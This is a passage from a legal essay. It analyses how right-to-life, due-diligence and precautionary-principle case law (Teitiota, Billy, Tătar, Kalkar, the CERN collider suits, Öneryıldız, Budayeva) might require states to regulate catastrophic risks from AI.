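The Committee applied much of the *Teitiota* standard again in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), although nobody was facing deportation. The eight Torres Strait Islanders who won on private life and culture had also argued that Australia's weak response to climate change violated their right to life. Australia replied that they were speculating about future harm, according to ESCR-Net's *Daniel Billy et al. vs. Australia (Torres Strait Islanders Petition)*. The Committee began with the broad language of its general comment but found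 no "real and reasonably foreseeable risk" to the islanders' lives. The legal blog Völkerrechtsblog explains that the Committee accepted that the islanders were especially vulnerable, but considered most of their claims to be about their culture. The Committee acknowledged that the islands might become uninhabitable within ten to fifteen years, but pointed to the measures Australia was already taking and thought there was time for more.

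*Why Did the UN Human Rights Committee Refuse Broader Protections*, a 2022 post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, argued that the Committee had borrowed a strict test from a deportation case when it could have used the "reasonably foreseeable" threshold. This criticism is persuasive because, if a state does not breach the right to life while it still has time to act, a test of foreseeability becomes close to a test of imminence. In one of the five separate opinions published with the Committee's views (UN Human Rights Committee, 2023), Arif Bulkan, Marcia Kran and Vasilka Sancin dissented from the finding on the right to life.

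In *Billy*, the Committee rejected the claim partly because the dangers it considered were ten to fifteen years away. Druzin and colleagues cite the case as evidence that a threat need not be imminent, since the Committee was willing to consider dangers that distant, but the case is at least as useful to a government as to a claimant.

The time left before a harm occurs is a less useful test for AI than for rising seas. Scientists can measure the sea and estimate when an island will flood, but nobody knows when an AI system might become capable of causing a catastrophe, and safeguards could take years to develop. Yuval Shany, lead author of the general comment, similarly said during its drafting that states had to deal with the causes of a threat, because waiting until the last minute was like "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". He nevertheless joined the majority in *Teitiota*.

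### Precaution as a lower threshold

Environmental law offers claimants an easier test, the precautionary principle. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay measures against environmental degradation, but someone still has to show that there is a threat. The principle covers only "cost-effective" measures. The declaration is not a treaty, so it does not bind states by itself.

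The European Court of Human Rights applied the precautionary principle in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), and Druzin and colleagues note its emphasis on the principle in paragraph 120. A father and son lived near a plant in Baia Mare that used cyanide to extract gold. In January 2000 a dam there burst and released contaminated water. The father and son could not prove that cyanide had made the son's asthma worse, but the court still found a violation of their right to respect for private life. The judgment binds Romania and shows that a claimant can win without proving that the hazard made anyone ill. However, the only doubt in the case was about the effect on the son's health, because cyanide is a known poison and the spill had already shown that the plant was dangerous.

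The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has made the clearest connection between precaution and due diligence. In 2011 its seabed chamber gave an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor companies to mine the deep ocean floor. The chamber held that due diligence requires these states to act when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if scientific evidence about the effects of mining is insufficient. In a 2024 advisory opinion on greenhouse gases that pollute the sea, the full tribunal said that states must apply the precautionary approach as part of their due diligence and cannot wait for scientific certainty.

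In both seabed mining and AI development, private companies are using a new technology whose effects scientists do not fully understand. But a government that sponsors a mining company formally takes on responsibility for supervising it, which governments do not do for AI developers. The tribunal was also interpreting the law of the sea, which does not require states to protect their residents' right to life. A human rights court could choose to extend the phrase "plausible indications" to human rights law.

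### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues reject a threshold like the one in *Osman* because it would make human rights law less useful against grave but uncertain risks. Their own argument, which starts from precaution, has four steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it covers dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
2. It helps to determine what the right to life requires, so the duty to protect covers grave dangers even when they are uncertain.
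3. AI could plausibly cause human extinction, which would be irreversible.
4. States must therefore regulate AI without waiting for proof.

Governments have written precaution into treaties on the climate, the ozone layer, the sea and biodiversity, and according to some leading textbooks there is a strong case that it has become customary law. International courts have been more hesitant. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted that the debate continued and that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. The seabed chamber went further in 2011, but saw only "a trend" towards customary law. Druzin and colleagues cite both rulings in a footnote, yet describe the principle's status with more confidence than either ruling supports.

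Their argument could hold without this claim. A judge can use precaution to help interpret a treaty that already binds the state, as the European Court did in *Tătar*, without deciding whether precaution is a general principle. The more important question would then be whether precaution applies to AI at all.

**From the environment to all technologies.** The scholars argue that precaution was always meant to protect people. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration, an early UN statement on the environment, mentions the right to life, and the Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development". Treaties have since applied precaution to chemicals, genetically modified organisms and food safety, and EU courts have extended it to health and consumer safety in general. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a case about e-cigarettes, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU lawmakers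 had to act once they knew of serious scientific information about the potential risks of a relatively new product.

However, the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law the precautionary principle applies only to the environment. The WTO's Appellate Body had said in 1998 that, at least outside environmental law, the principle had not yet received "authoritative formulation". The treaties on chemicals and food may even be evidence against a general rule, because they suggest that states accept precaution one subject at a time. The EU rulings apply only within EU law.

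States have not yet made a comparable choice about catastrophic risks from AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires each party to assess whether to ban or suspend uses it considers incompatible with human rights. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty does not specifically address existential risk. They have good reasons to extend the principle to AI, since waiting for proof could be as disastrous there as it is with the climate, but little evidence that states have agreed to it.

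The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in its 2017 advisory opinion that states must follow the precautionary principle to protect the right to life when serious and irreversible environmental damage is possible. This requirement is stronger than the UN Human Rights Committee's "due regard" standard, but it too is about the environment.

Another paragraph of *General comment No. 36* may help the argument more. The UN Human Rights Committee considers that states should not develop autonomous weapons that lack "human compassion and judgment" unless their use is shown to comply with the right to life. This precautionary rule for a form of AI requires evidence of compliance before development, rather than evidence of harm. But its reach is limited, because weapons are designed to kill, whereas a general-purpose model can also help doctors and chemists, and because the Committee was only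 interpreting the treaty.

**Whether extinction is plausible enough.** The scholars accept that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. They cite warnings from prominent researchers and a 2022 survey in which more than a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These are expert opinions, and a court would probably want to know what they are based on. Some form of precaution may still be possible. In 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador Robert van Lierop said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when defending early action on climate change on behalf of small island states, although the evidence was weaker then than it is now.

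The article also says that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero". A non-zero risk cannot be the threshold, because hardly any technology has a risk of exactly zero, and governments would have no way to decide which ones to regulate. "Plausible indications" is a better test because the claimant has to point to evidence, such as an experiment, an incident or a credible account of how the harm would happen. The irreversibility of extinction is a reason to require less evidence, but it is not evidence that a technology could cause extinction.

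A claimant could also avoid the argument over extinction. The right to life covers much smaller disasters, so she could rely on evidence that a model helps people to make pathogens or attack hospitals' computer systems. If the risk of such a disaster is easier to demonstrate, it makes a better legal case, even if extinction worries her most.

Druzin and colleagues themselves set out a weaker reading of precaution, under which states may take precautions but don't have to. The international lawyer James Crawford wrote that the principle can imply that precautionary regulation "is justified" when evidence about a risk is unclear. On this reading, a government that restricts AI can defend itself if another state accuses it of breaking trade rules, but a government that does nothing has not broken the law. Much of the WTO case law fits this reading. The Appellate Body has allowed governments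 to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when they set health policy, but it did not say they had to.

The tribunal's opinions on the sea and *Tătar* both support an obligation, but Romania's failure in *Tătar* was that it did not assess the risk and inform the public. These sources best support a duty to investigate once there are plausible indications of grave danger, and then to take whatever measures are reasonable in light of the findings. Those measures could eventually include licensing or even a ban. But the sources do not go as far as supporting an automatic duty to regulate a technology because experts are worried about it. The scholars leave open what form the regulation should take. Critics object that precaution would sacrifice AI's benefits, but that objection concerns how far a state must go rather than when its duty begins.

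### Who has to prove what

Some versions of precaution would reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to carry out a risky activity has to show that it is safe. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina argued before the International Court of Justice that precaution required Uruguay to prove that a mill on the river between the two countries would not cause significant damage. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting their treaty about the river, but said that this did not reverse the burden of proof. The judgment binds only those two states, but lawyers in other disputes would have to explain why a different rule should apply.

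Druzin and colleagues would nonetheless place the burden of proof on AI developers, who know most about their own products. They cite Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who reasoned in his 1995 dissent in a case about French nuclear tests that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. They concede that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support.

*Pulp Mills* was about proof in court, so it does not stop a legislature from requiring companies to show that their products are safe before selling them, as many countries do for medicines. Without such a law, a claimant needs some evidence that a developer's model is dangerous, and cannot win just by saying that the developer has never proved it safe.

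Human rights bodies sometimes ease the claimant's burden of proof. In an old case against Uruguay, the UN Human Rights Committee accepted a complainant's allegations because only the government had the relevant information and it had not given a satisfactory explanation. New Zealand argued that Teitiota's case was different. With AI, companies may have test results that the government has never seen. The claimant would then have to argue that officials should have asked for them.

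### The thresholds applied to a disputed risk

Suppose that experts disagree about whether a new AI system could contribute to a catastrophe, and that nobody can give a reliable probability. The thresholds would probably lead to these results:

| Threshold | Where it comes from | Would the disputed risk meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real and immediate risk to identified people | *Osman*, a binding judgment | Almost certainly not, unless officials had specific warning of an attack |
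| Real, personal and reasonably foreseeable risk | *Teitiota*, a non-binding decision on deportation | Probably not, because everyone would share the risk |
| Real and reasonably foreseeable risk, taking account of the time left to act | *Billy*, a non-binding decision | Probably not while the government could still take protective measures |
| Reasonably foreseeable threat | *General comment No. 36*, a non-binding interpretation | Possibly, if there were credible evidence of how the harm could happen |
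| Serious risk from a hazardous activity, even without proof that it caused illness | *Tătar*, a binding judgment on private life | Possibly, for someone with a personal connection to a particular facility; the state would have to assess the risk and inform the public |
| Plausible indications of potential risks | The sea tribunal's 2011 advisory opinion | Yes, if there were evidence beyond general alarm and a court extended the test to AI |
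| Respected scientific opinion, even from a minority | WTO rulings on health measures | Probably, but this would only permit the government to act |
| Failure to prove that the activity is safe | A reversed burden of proof, which the court rejected in *Pulp Mills* | Yes, but international law does not generally recognise this threshold |

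## What courts and treaty bodies decided about nuclear technology and particle colliders

Since the 1970s, people have asked courts and treaty bodies to act against reactors, radioactive waste, bomb tests and a particle collider that they believed could kill huge numbers of people. None of the claimants in the best-known cases won, and most lost before the court or treaty body examined the danger. The German Constitutional Court came closest to examining it. The government won there too, but the court's standard is stricter on governments than the results suggest.

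### The fast breeder at Kalkar

In December 1972 German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Fast breeders run on plutonium and can produce more of it than they use. The owner of a farm less than a mile away asked the courts to revoke the permit and lost in the lower court. The regional appeal court then asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could leave such a dangerous technology to the general licensing rules in its Atomic Energy Act.

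In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (the Bundesverfassungsgericht) upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The court applied the German constitution rather than a human rights treaty, so the decision binds only German authorities.

The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution that existing scientific knowledge and technology required. The court read this to mean that the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, though not zero, and that it had to be lower the worse the consequences would be. Serious harm had to be practically impossible, judged by practical reason and the best available science. Any doubt beyond that point came from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens had to bear this "residual risk" as part of life in a technological society.

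The court left the choice for or against breeders to parliament and the government, because judges had no legal criteria for assessing a technology whose value could not yet be known. But every state body had to make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time, and new developments could oblige parliament to reconsider. The judges excused parliament for not yet having studied the full consequences of breeders, partly because Kalkar was a prototype and no decision on industrial use would come before the 1990s. That reasoning would hardly apply to AI systems that companies already sell to the public. A government with no licensing law for AI would also struggle to rely on *Kalkar*, because the court approved the reactor's treatment under a strict licensing law.

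The SNR 300 fast breeder power station was completed but never commissioned, and the project ended in 1991 (Marth 1994, *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder in the Ups and Downs*).

### Neighbours of Swiss reactors

In 1990 the operator of the Mühleberg nuclear power station, near Bern, applied to extend its licence. People living nearby objected that the plant was unsafe. The Swiss government rejected their objections, and no Swiss court could review its decision. The residents complained to Strasbourg that they had been denied access to a court, which Article 6(1) of the European Convention guarantees in disputes over civil rights. They did not rely on the right to life.

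The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the court, found a violation in 1996. Trechsel (1996), one of the dissenters, argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Mr. S. Trechsel* that Article 6 did not apply to the licence, which he considered a matter of national importance and heated public debate. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights also held, by twelve votes to eight, that Article 6 did not apply. It found that the residents had not shown that they personally faced a "serious, specific and imminent danger", so the connection between the licence and their rights was "too tenuous and remote".

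The court never decided whether Mühleberg was safe or whether Switzerland had adequately protected people living nearby. Under its reasoning, residents who wanted a court to examine the evidence of danger first had to prove the danger. In a dissent joined by six colleagues in *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland*, Judge Pettiti (1997) pointed out that nuclear dangers are major, lasting and cross-border, and that fallout from Chernobyl was still affecting western Europe.

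In *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000), neighbours of another Swiss plant presented an expert report but lost. According to the summary on InforMEA, an environmental law portal, they too had failed to show a danger that was "above all, imminent". According to the extract on the legal database Lexploria, the court also did not want Article 6 to be used to contest "the very principle of the use of nuclear energy" or to move the final decision on each plant from governments to judges.

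Someone bringing a claim about AI could expect to face both objections. The first is now weaker, at least against associations, because the Swiss women's association won its access-to-court complaint in *KlimaSeniorinnen* even though much of the harm it feared lay in the future. The second still has force against a claimant who asks a court to stop AI development in general, but much less against one who asks it to check whether the authorities assessed a particular system.

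### Radioactive waste and bomb tests

The UN Human Rights Committee declared two complaints about radiation inadmissible. Both relied on the right to life, but the Committee rejected them for different reasons.

Between 1945 and 1952 a state-owned refinery dumped nuclear waste around Port Hope, a town of 10,000 people in Ontario. Residents unknowingly used some of it as building material. By 1980 the authorities had cleared about 400 sites, but roughly 200,000 tons remained in eight "temporary" dumps, one about a hundred yards from the public swimming pool. In *EHP v. Canada* (1982), the head of a local environmental group complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee on behalf of herself, 129 named residents and the town's future generations. She wanted Canada to move the waste away from people.

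The Committee accepted that she could complain for herself and the named residents, and said that the case raised "serious issues" about the duty to protect life. It left open whether anyone could complain for future generations. She lost because she had not first gone to the Canadian courts, where she could have sued the owners of the dumps or asked for an order against the nuclear regulator. She had argued that going to court was pointless because radiation injuries take decades to appear and are hard to prove. The Committee answered, among other things, that she could now rely on the right to life in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which had come into force in April 1982, two years after she complained.

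The outcome of *Bordes and Temeharo v. France* (1996) depended on whether the complainants qualified as victims. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume underground nuclear tests on two atolls in the South Pacific. French citizens living in Polynesia complained that radioactive material would leak into the sea and the food chain. They also argued that further explosions would crack the atolls and make a catastrophic accident more likely. France carried out six tests while the complaint was pending.

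The Committee found that the claimants had not shown they were victims of either past harm or an imminent threat. It observed that even the scientists concerned disagreed sharply about the danger of a catastrophic accident, and that it had no means of establishing who was right. The Committee lacked the means because it decides complaints on written submissions and has no laboratory, inspectors or court-appointed experts. The scientific disagreement therefore helped France, whereas under the precautionary principle it would have been a weak reason for inaction.

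Port Hope is the less discouraging of the two decisions for claimants, because the Committee took the danger seriously and the claimant in that case could have removed the obstacle.

### Nuclear weapons

In the same 1996 decision, the Committee did not uphold the complaint but repeated its view that nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to the right to life. Its current position is in paragraph 66 of *General comment No. 36*, a non-binding interpretation. Under that paragraph, the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction, especially nuclear weapons, is incompatible with respect for the right to life and may be a crime under international law. The paragraph also calls on states to refrain from developing or stockpiling such weapons, destroy those they have, guard against accidental use and keep them out of the hands of non-state actors.

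Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but China are parties to the Covenant. Several, including the United States, objected while the Committee was drafting the comment. Their best authority is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which found no comprehensive ban on them in treaties or custom. The court thought that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but could not say whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. It also said that in wartime the same law determines whether a killing is "arbitrary" under the Covenant. On this view, the Committee cannot interpret the Covenant to ban weapons that states have declined to ban by treaty.

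The Committee partly conceded the point. Paragraph 66 requires states to take disarmament measures "in accordance with their international obligations", which a nuclear power can read as adding nothing to the treaties it has already accepted. The Committee's 1984 comment had gone further by calling for nuclear weapons to be recognized as crimes against humanity.

The requirement to keep such weapons from non-state actors is far less controversial, and it is the most directly relevant to AI. It covers biological as well as nuclear weapons. In Resolution 1540 (2004), the UN Security Council required every state to adopt laws against non-state actors acquiring them, and all five of its nuclear-armed permanent members voted in favour. If a company's model gave an amateur real help in making a pathogen, the company's government would therefore struggle to argue that the Committee had invented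 the duty. The government could still dispute what the duty required it to do to a company that had not intended to help anyone make a weapon.

### The attempts to stop the collider

CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that belongs to its member governments. Its Large Hadron Collider sends protons round a 27-kilometre tunnel under the French-Swiss border and collides them at higher energies than any earlier machine. Under some theories of gravity, these collisions could create microscopic black holes, and a few critics feared that one might survive, grow and swallow the Earth.

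CERN's safety group, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), found no risk. Physicists expected any black hole the collider produced to evaporate immediately. Even if one did not, the evidence suggested it would be harmless. Cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere since long before humans existed, without destroying the Earth, and dense stars such as white dwarfs could not have survived if tiny black holes could destroy them.

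Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued in several countries. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law professor's account of the litigation, describes how a Swiss case failed because CERN has immunity under its treaty with Switzerland. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government, which had helped fund the collider, to demand an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 because American involvement was too slight, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". In 2010, an American court found no "credible threat of harm" (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*).

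Other opponents filed a complaint against Austria, a CERN member, at the European Court of Human Rights and asked for an urgent temporary order to stop the launch. On 29 August 2008, less than two weeks before CERN switched the collider on, the court refused the order in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the complaint about the right to life was still pending. The refusal is a weak precedent because it doesn't show whether the judges doubted the danger or thought Austria was the wrong state to sue.

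### What the German court required

Courts gave detailed reasons in only one collider case, brought by a German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN. She asked the German courts to make her government use its CERN membership to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached. She said that, at worst, the planet had less than five years left. Two administrative courts ruled against her, and in February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to take the case (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

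The court nevertheless said that the greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could have "apocalyptic" consequences, current scientific and technical knowledge must practically rule them out. Paragraph 13 goes further than anything in the human rights treaties. It requires the state to take suitable precautions if there is a comprehensible possibility of catastrophe that scientists are discussing or that experts cannot entirely exclude. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

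Before any of this applied, the claimant had to give a coherent account of the danger. Officials had no duty to disprove every public warning, because they could not otherwise tell relevant warnings from "hypothetical prophecies". She had to engage with the counterarguments at a competent scientific level and give a causal explanation that others could check independently. Some of her scenarios involved an "atto-quasar" and superfluidity, ideas that by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. General distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. The Independent's *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* reported that the judges concluded she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen.

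The scale of the feared disaster did not excuse her from this, and the court distinguished *Kalkar* on this point. Everyone in the nuclear cases had agreed that the radioactivity existed and was deadly, but they disagreed about whether engineers could contain it. In the collider case, it was disputed whether the hazard existed at all. Most scientists thought the black-hole scenarios had been refuted, and even the minority who took them seriously claimed only that nobody had refuted them.

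The decision came from a three-judge chamber that declined to hear the case, so its statements about when a state must act were not necessary to the result, and a later German court might not follow them. Still, they are the fullest attempt by any constitutional court to say what the right to life requires when someone predicts the end of the world.

### Johnson's proposal

The German judges checked whether the government had made a responsible assessment instead of choosing between scientists, and the government had adopted the prevailing scientific view. In a later case, the higher administrative court in Münster relied on CERN's own safety reports from 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. Johnson objects to this kind of reliance because nearly everyone qualified to assess the collider wanted it to run. Particle physicists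 also risked their careers by speaking out, and if the collider destroyed the Earth, no one would be left to blame those who had stayed silent.

He also thinks that the ordinary legal tools fail. American judges assess expert evidence partly by whether a theory is testable and whether other scientists accept it. But the test in this case was the experiment that the claimants wanted to stop, and the scientists whose acceptance counted were the people whose judgment was in question. Cost-benefit analysis does no better. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had calculated that an earlier American collider would make a net loss of $100 million, once he included a one-in-ten-million annual chance of human extinction. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses, the yearly benefits of research and the value of a life, and the loss became a gain of $1.1 billion. (He seems to have left out Posner's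 doubling of the figure to allow for future lives. Restoring it reduces the gain to about $950 million, which makes the same point.)

Johnson would have judges examine the people and the process, which courts know how to do. They would ask four questions:

- Is the theory behind the safety claim new or changing quickly?
- How likely are mistakes in the calculations, data or assumptions?
- Could group loyalty or wishful thinking have distorted the assessment?
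- Did its authors have something to gain?

CERN does badly on all four. Physicists said in 1999 that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but theorists showed in 2001 that the collider might. CERN's 2003 report relied on the theory that black holes evaporate. A respected physicist questioned that theory in 2004, and by 2008 CERN had a new argument based on white dwarfs. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) adds that a magnet unit exploded during a test in 2007 because of a simple design error that four engineering reviews had missed. When experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that they have made a mistake may be many times larger than that probability.

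This last argument is hard to answer, and it applies well beyond physics. The method as a whole is less convincing as a way to decide cases. Most frontier research involves new theories and experts with careers at stake, so a judge who treated these as grounds for an injunction could stop almost any of it. Johnson's history also makes the safety case look more changeable than it was. John Ellis, one of CERN's safety reviewers, said that the answer to each new scare was again cosmic rays, an argument that survived the revisions. In the same interview he called the reviews a "foregone conclusion", which is the attitude Johnson worries about. Johnson's questions work best as a reason to order an independent assessment, which would have delayed CERN somewhat without requiring a judge to rule on black holes.

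### When experts agree, disagree or warn about their own work

Nearly all physicists thought the collider was safe, so the claimants' case would have been difficult under any of the tests, and the German court was probably right to reject it. AI claimants would not face such a consensus, because researchers disagree openly about catastrophic risk. AI also has no equivalent of the evidence that reassured physicists, which was that similar particle collisions have occurred harmlessly in nature for billions of years.

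If experts disagree, the result may depend on which body hears the case. In *Bordes*, the dispute between scientists was a reason the Committee did not take the case further. Under paragraph 13 of the German decision, serious scientific discussion of a catastrophe is enough to require precautions. A claimant with the same evidence could therefore fail before the Committee but have a reasonable case in the German court, provided she could explain how the harm would happen.

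No court has yet decided a case in which the people building the technology warned that it might cause a catastrophe. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This makes AI more comparable to the reactor in *Kalkar*, because a government can hardly dismiss a hazard as fantasy when its own leading companies describe it. But the signatories did not explain how AI would kill people, as was already known for plutonium, and a sceptical judge might suspect the companies of exaggerating the power of their products. Test results showing that a model helps with a dangerous task would meet the German requirement far better than the statement does.

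The warnings also reverse only part of Johnson's problem. Developers who say that AI could be disastrous are mostly speaking against their commercial interest. But when the same companies say that their safeguards make a new model safe to release, they have a stake in the conclusion, as CERN did when it said its collider was safe, and a court has the same reasons to want an independent check.

Claimants in a new case would certainly face some of the same obstacles. They would still have to go through national courts first, show that they themselves are threatened, and overcome judges' reluctance to replace the government's assessment with their own. Suing a state with little control over the project, as Wagner and Sancho did, would fail again. Immunity, which protected CERN, would not be an obstacle, because private companies have none and the state where they operate can regulate them directly.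 It could become one again if governments created a joint international laboratory, as proposed under the name "CERN for AI". The German court expressly left open whether a state must protect people from an international organisation it belongs to.

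## What due diligence requires a state to do

Once there is enough evidence of danger, a court applies the due diligence standard and asks whether the government took reasonable measures. Courts have spelled out in considerable detail what "reasonable" means in practice. The most useful cases concern a rubbish tip in Istanbul and a mountain town in the Caucasus, where officials received written warnings and did almost nothing.

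### From smelter fumes to disappearances

The standard began as a rule between states. In *Trail Smelter*, a private company ran the plant, but the tribunal held Canada responsible for the fumes. It awarded damages and set rules for running the smelter. The company had to use instruments to record the weather and the sulphur dioxide in the air, and to cut its emissions when the season and the wind made damage likely. The tribunal could set such detailed rules only because the two governments had agreed beforehand to let it.

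In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In *Corfu Channel* (1949) the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The court said that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there, but a claimant who cannot gather evidence there may rely more freely on inference. The court inferred that Albania knew because it kept a close watch on the strait and its lookouts would have noticed the minelaying.

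A government that regularly inspected its AI laboratories would also find it hard to deny knowing about a dangerous model. Under *Corfu Channel*, a government that had never inspected them might avoid responsibility, but the human rights test also covers what officials ought to have known.

The due diligence standard entered human rights law in 1988, with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras*. Armed men in civilian clothes had kidnapped Manfredo Velásquez, a student, in the Honduran capital in September 1981. He was one of more than a hundred people who disappeared in the country in those years. The court held that when a private person commits a crime, the state can be responsible for its own lack of due diligence in preventing the crime or responding to it. Prevention includes legal, political, administrative and cultural measures. The state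 must also investigate seriously on its own initiative, without waiting for the family to produce evidence.

The judgment binds Honduras. The court concluded that men acting under cover of public authority had taken Velásquez, so it did not need its statement about private crimes to decide the case. Later courts have followed that statement so often that its not being needed there hardly matters now.

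### Conduct and result

The duty to protect is an obligation of conduct, so a state can meet it even if the harm occurs, just as a surgeon can operate competently and still lose the patient. The Inter-American Court said in *Velásquez Rodríguez* that a violation does not in itself prove that the state failed to take preventive measures. Some other treaty duties require a particular result. A state that has promised to abolish the death penalty breaks its promise whenever it executes someone, however hard some of its officials tried to prevent the execution.

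Whether a state has met the standard therefore depends on what it did to prevent harm, whether or not people died. International courts have not always accepted that a state can breach its duty when no harm occurs. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbian pressure would have worked, but the court added that a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place. Such a rule would be useless for human extinction. The UN Human Rights Committee's approach suits the problem much better because it does not require anyone to have died.

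Judges decide whether a state has met an obligation of conduct by comparing what the government did with what a reasonably careful government would have done, so good intentions are not enough. In its 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, the sea tribunal's seabed chamber called due diligence a variable concept. Measures that were once careful enough may fall short as scientists learn more, and riskier activities call for stricter measures. A government that relied on voluntary promises from AI developers in 2023 may have acted reasonably, but the same reliance could be a breach a few years later if the models have become much more dangerous.

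Parts of the standard are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a government has passed a law on a dangerous activity, commissioned a risk assessment, or opened an investigation after an accident. Claimants usually do best when the state has failed to take a step of this sort, because a judge doesn't have to decide how much care would have been enough.

### The tip at Ümraniye

In 1991 the district council of Ümraniye, in Istanbul, was preparing to sue the city council over a rubbish tip that four districts shared, and asked a local court for an expert opinion. The European Court of Human Rights later recorded that the experts were a professor of environmental engineering, a land registry official and a forensic doctor. In their report of 7 May 1991, they found that the tip did not meet the technical rules and that nobody had taken measures to prevent an explosion of the methane that rotting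 refuse gives off. According to Housing Rights Watch's *Öneryildiz v. Turquie*, the report set off a series of disputes between the mayors. These were still unresolved on 28 April 1993, when the methane exploded and a landslide of refuse buried some ten houses in the slum below. Thirty-nine people died, including nine close relatives of a resident called Maşallah Öneryıldız.

In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. The court held that the duty to protect life applies to any activity, public or private, that may put life at risk, and especially to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. A state needs laws that govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of such activities, and that compel everyone concerned to take practical precautions. It also needs procedures for finding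 faults in the process and mistakes by the people in charge. The court particularly emphasized the public's right to information.

Turkey failed on nearly all of this. It had regulations on waste, but the authorities neither enforced them at the tip nor closed it. The court thought that installing a gas-extraction system in time could have been effective without diverting too much public money. Turkey could not show that it had told the residents about the danger, and the court added that a warning alone would not have excused the lack of practical measures. The government argued that the residents had built their homes illegally, but the court answered that officials had let them live there for years and had collected council tax from them.

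Turkey's response to the deaths was a separate violation. Turkish courts convicted two mayors of neglecting their official duties, fined each of them the equivalent of less than ten euros and suspended the fines. The charge did not concern the deaths. Civil claims or disciplinary action can be enough after an accidental death, but the European Court held that they are not enough when officials knew the likely consequences of a dangerous activity and failed to use their powers. In that situation, failing to prosecute anyone for endangering life may itself breach the treaty.

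### The mudslides at Tyrnauz

The town of Tyrnauz lies in a valley near Mount Elbrus in southern Russia, where mudslides are common in summer. It had a new dam to hold back the mud, but a slide in August 1999 badly damaged it. The Mountain Institute, a state agency that monitored mountain hazards, called for an independent survey of the damage. In January 2000 it warned that repairs might not be feasible in time and asked for observation posts to alert the town. The authorities neither repaired the dam nor set up the posts, which would have been fairly cheap.

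The first mudslide reached Tyrnauz late on 18 July 2000. The mud fell back the next morning and some people went home, apparently unaware that they should stay away. A stronger slide followed that afternoon. By 25 July the official count was eight dead, including Khalimat Budayeva's husband, and residents said others were missing. About a week later prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation.

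In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court again found that the state had violated the right to life, both before and after the disaster, a mudslide. Russia had no working defences or warning system, and its inquiry examined the immediate cause of death but not whether officials were to blame. The court also said that governments deserve more leeway over natural disasters, which are beyond human control, than over dangerous activities people choose to carry out. A court would therefore probably judge a government's supervision of AI companies more strictly than its preparations for a mudslide.

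Both judgments are binding, but their use as precedents for AI is limited. Engineers knew how to vent methane and how to watch a mountainside, so the judges could point to a cheap remedy that the state had ignored. Nobody has an equally reliable remedy for a model that might help someone build a weapon. The argument for requiring licensing, inspection, public information and investigation is stronger, because a government can do all of these before anyone has solved the technical problem.

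*Cannavacciuolo*, the 2025 judgment about waste dumping near Naples, comes a little closer. Private businesses and criminal groups had dumped, buried and burned the waste for decades, and scientists could not determine exactly how it had affected each resident's health. The European Court held that this uncertainty did not excuse Italy's slow and uncoordinated response, and found a violation of the right to life. It gave Italy two years to adopt a comprehensive strategy, create an independent body to monitor it and set up a public source of information. A government could take similar measures for AI while experts still disagreed about the size of the risk. But the danger near Naples was already present, since people were breathing the smoke.

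### The enhanced standard

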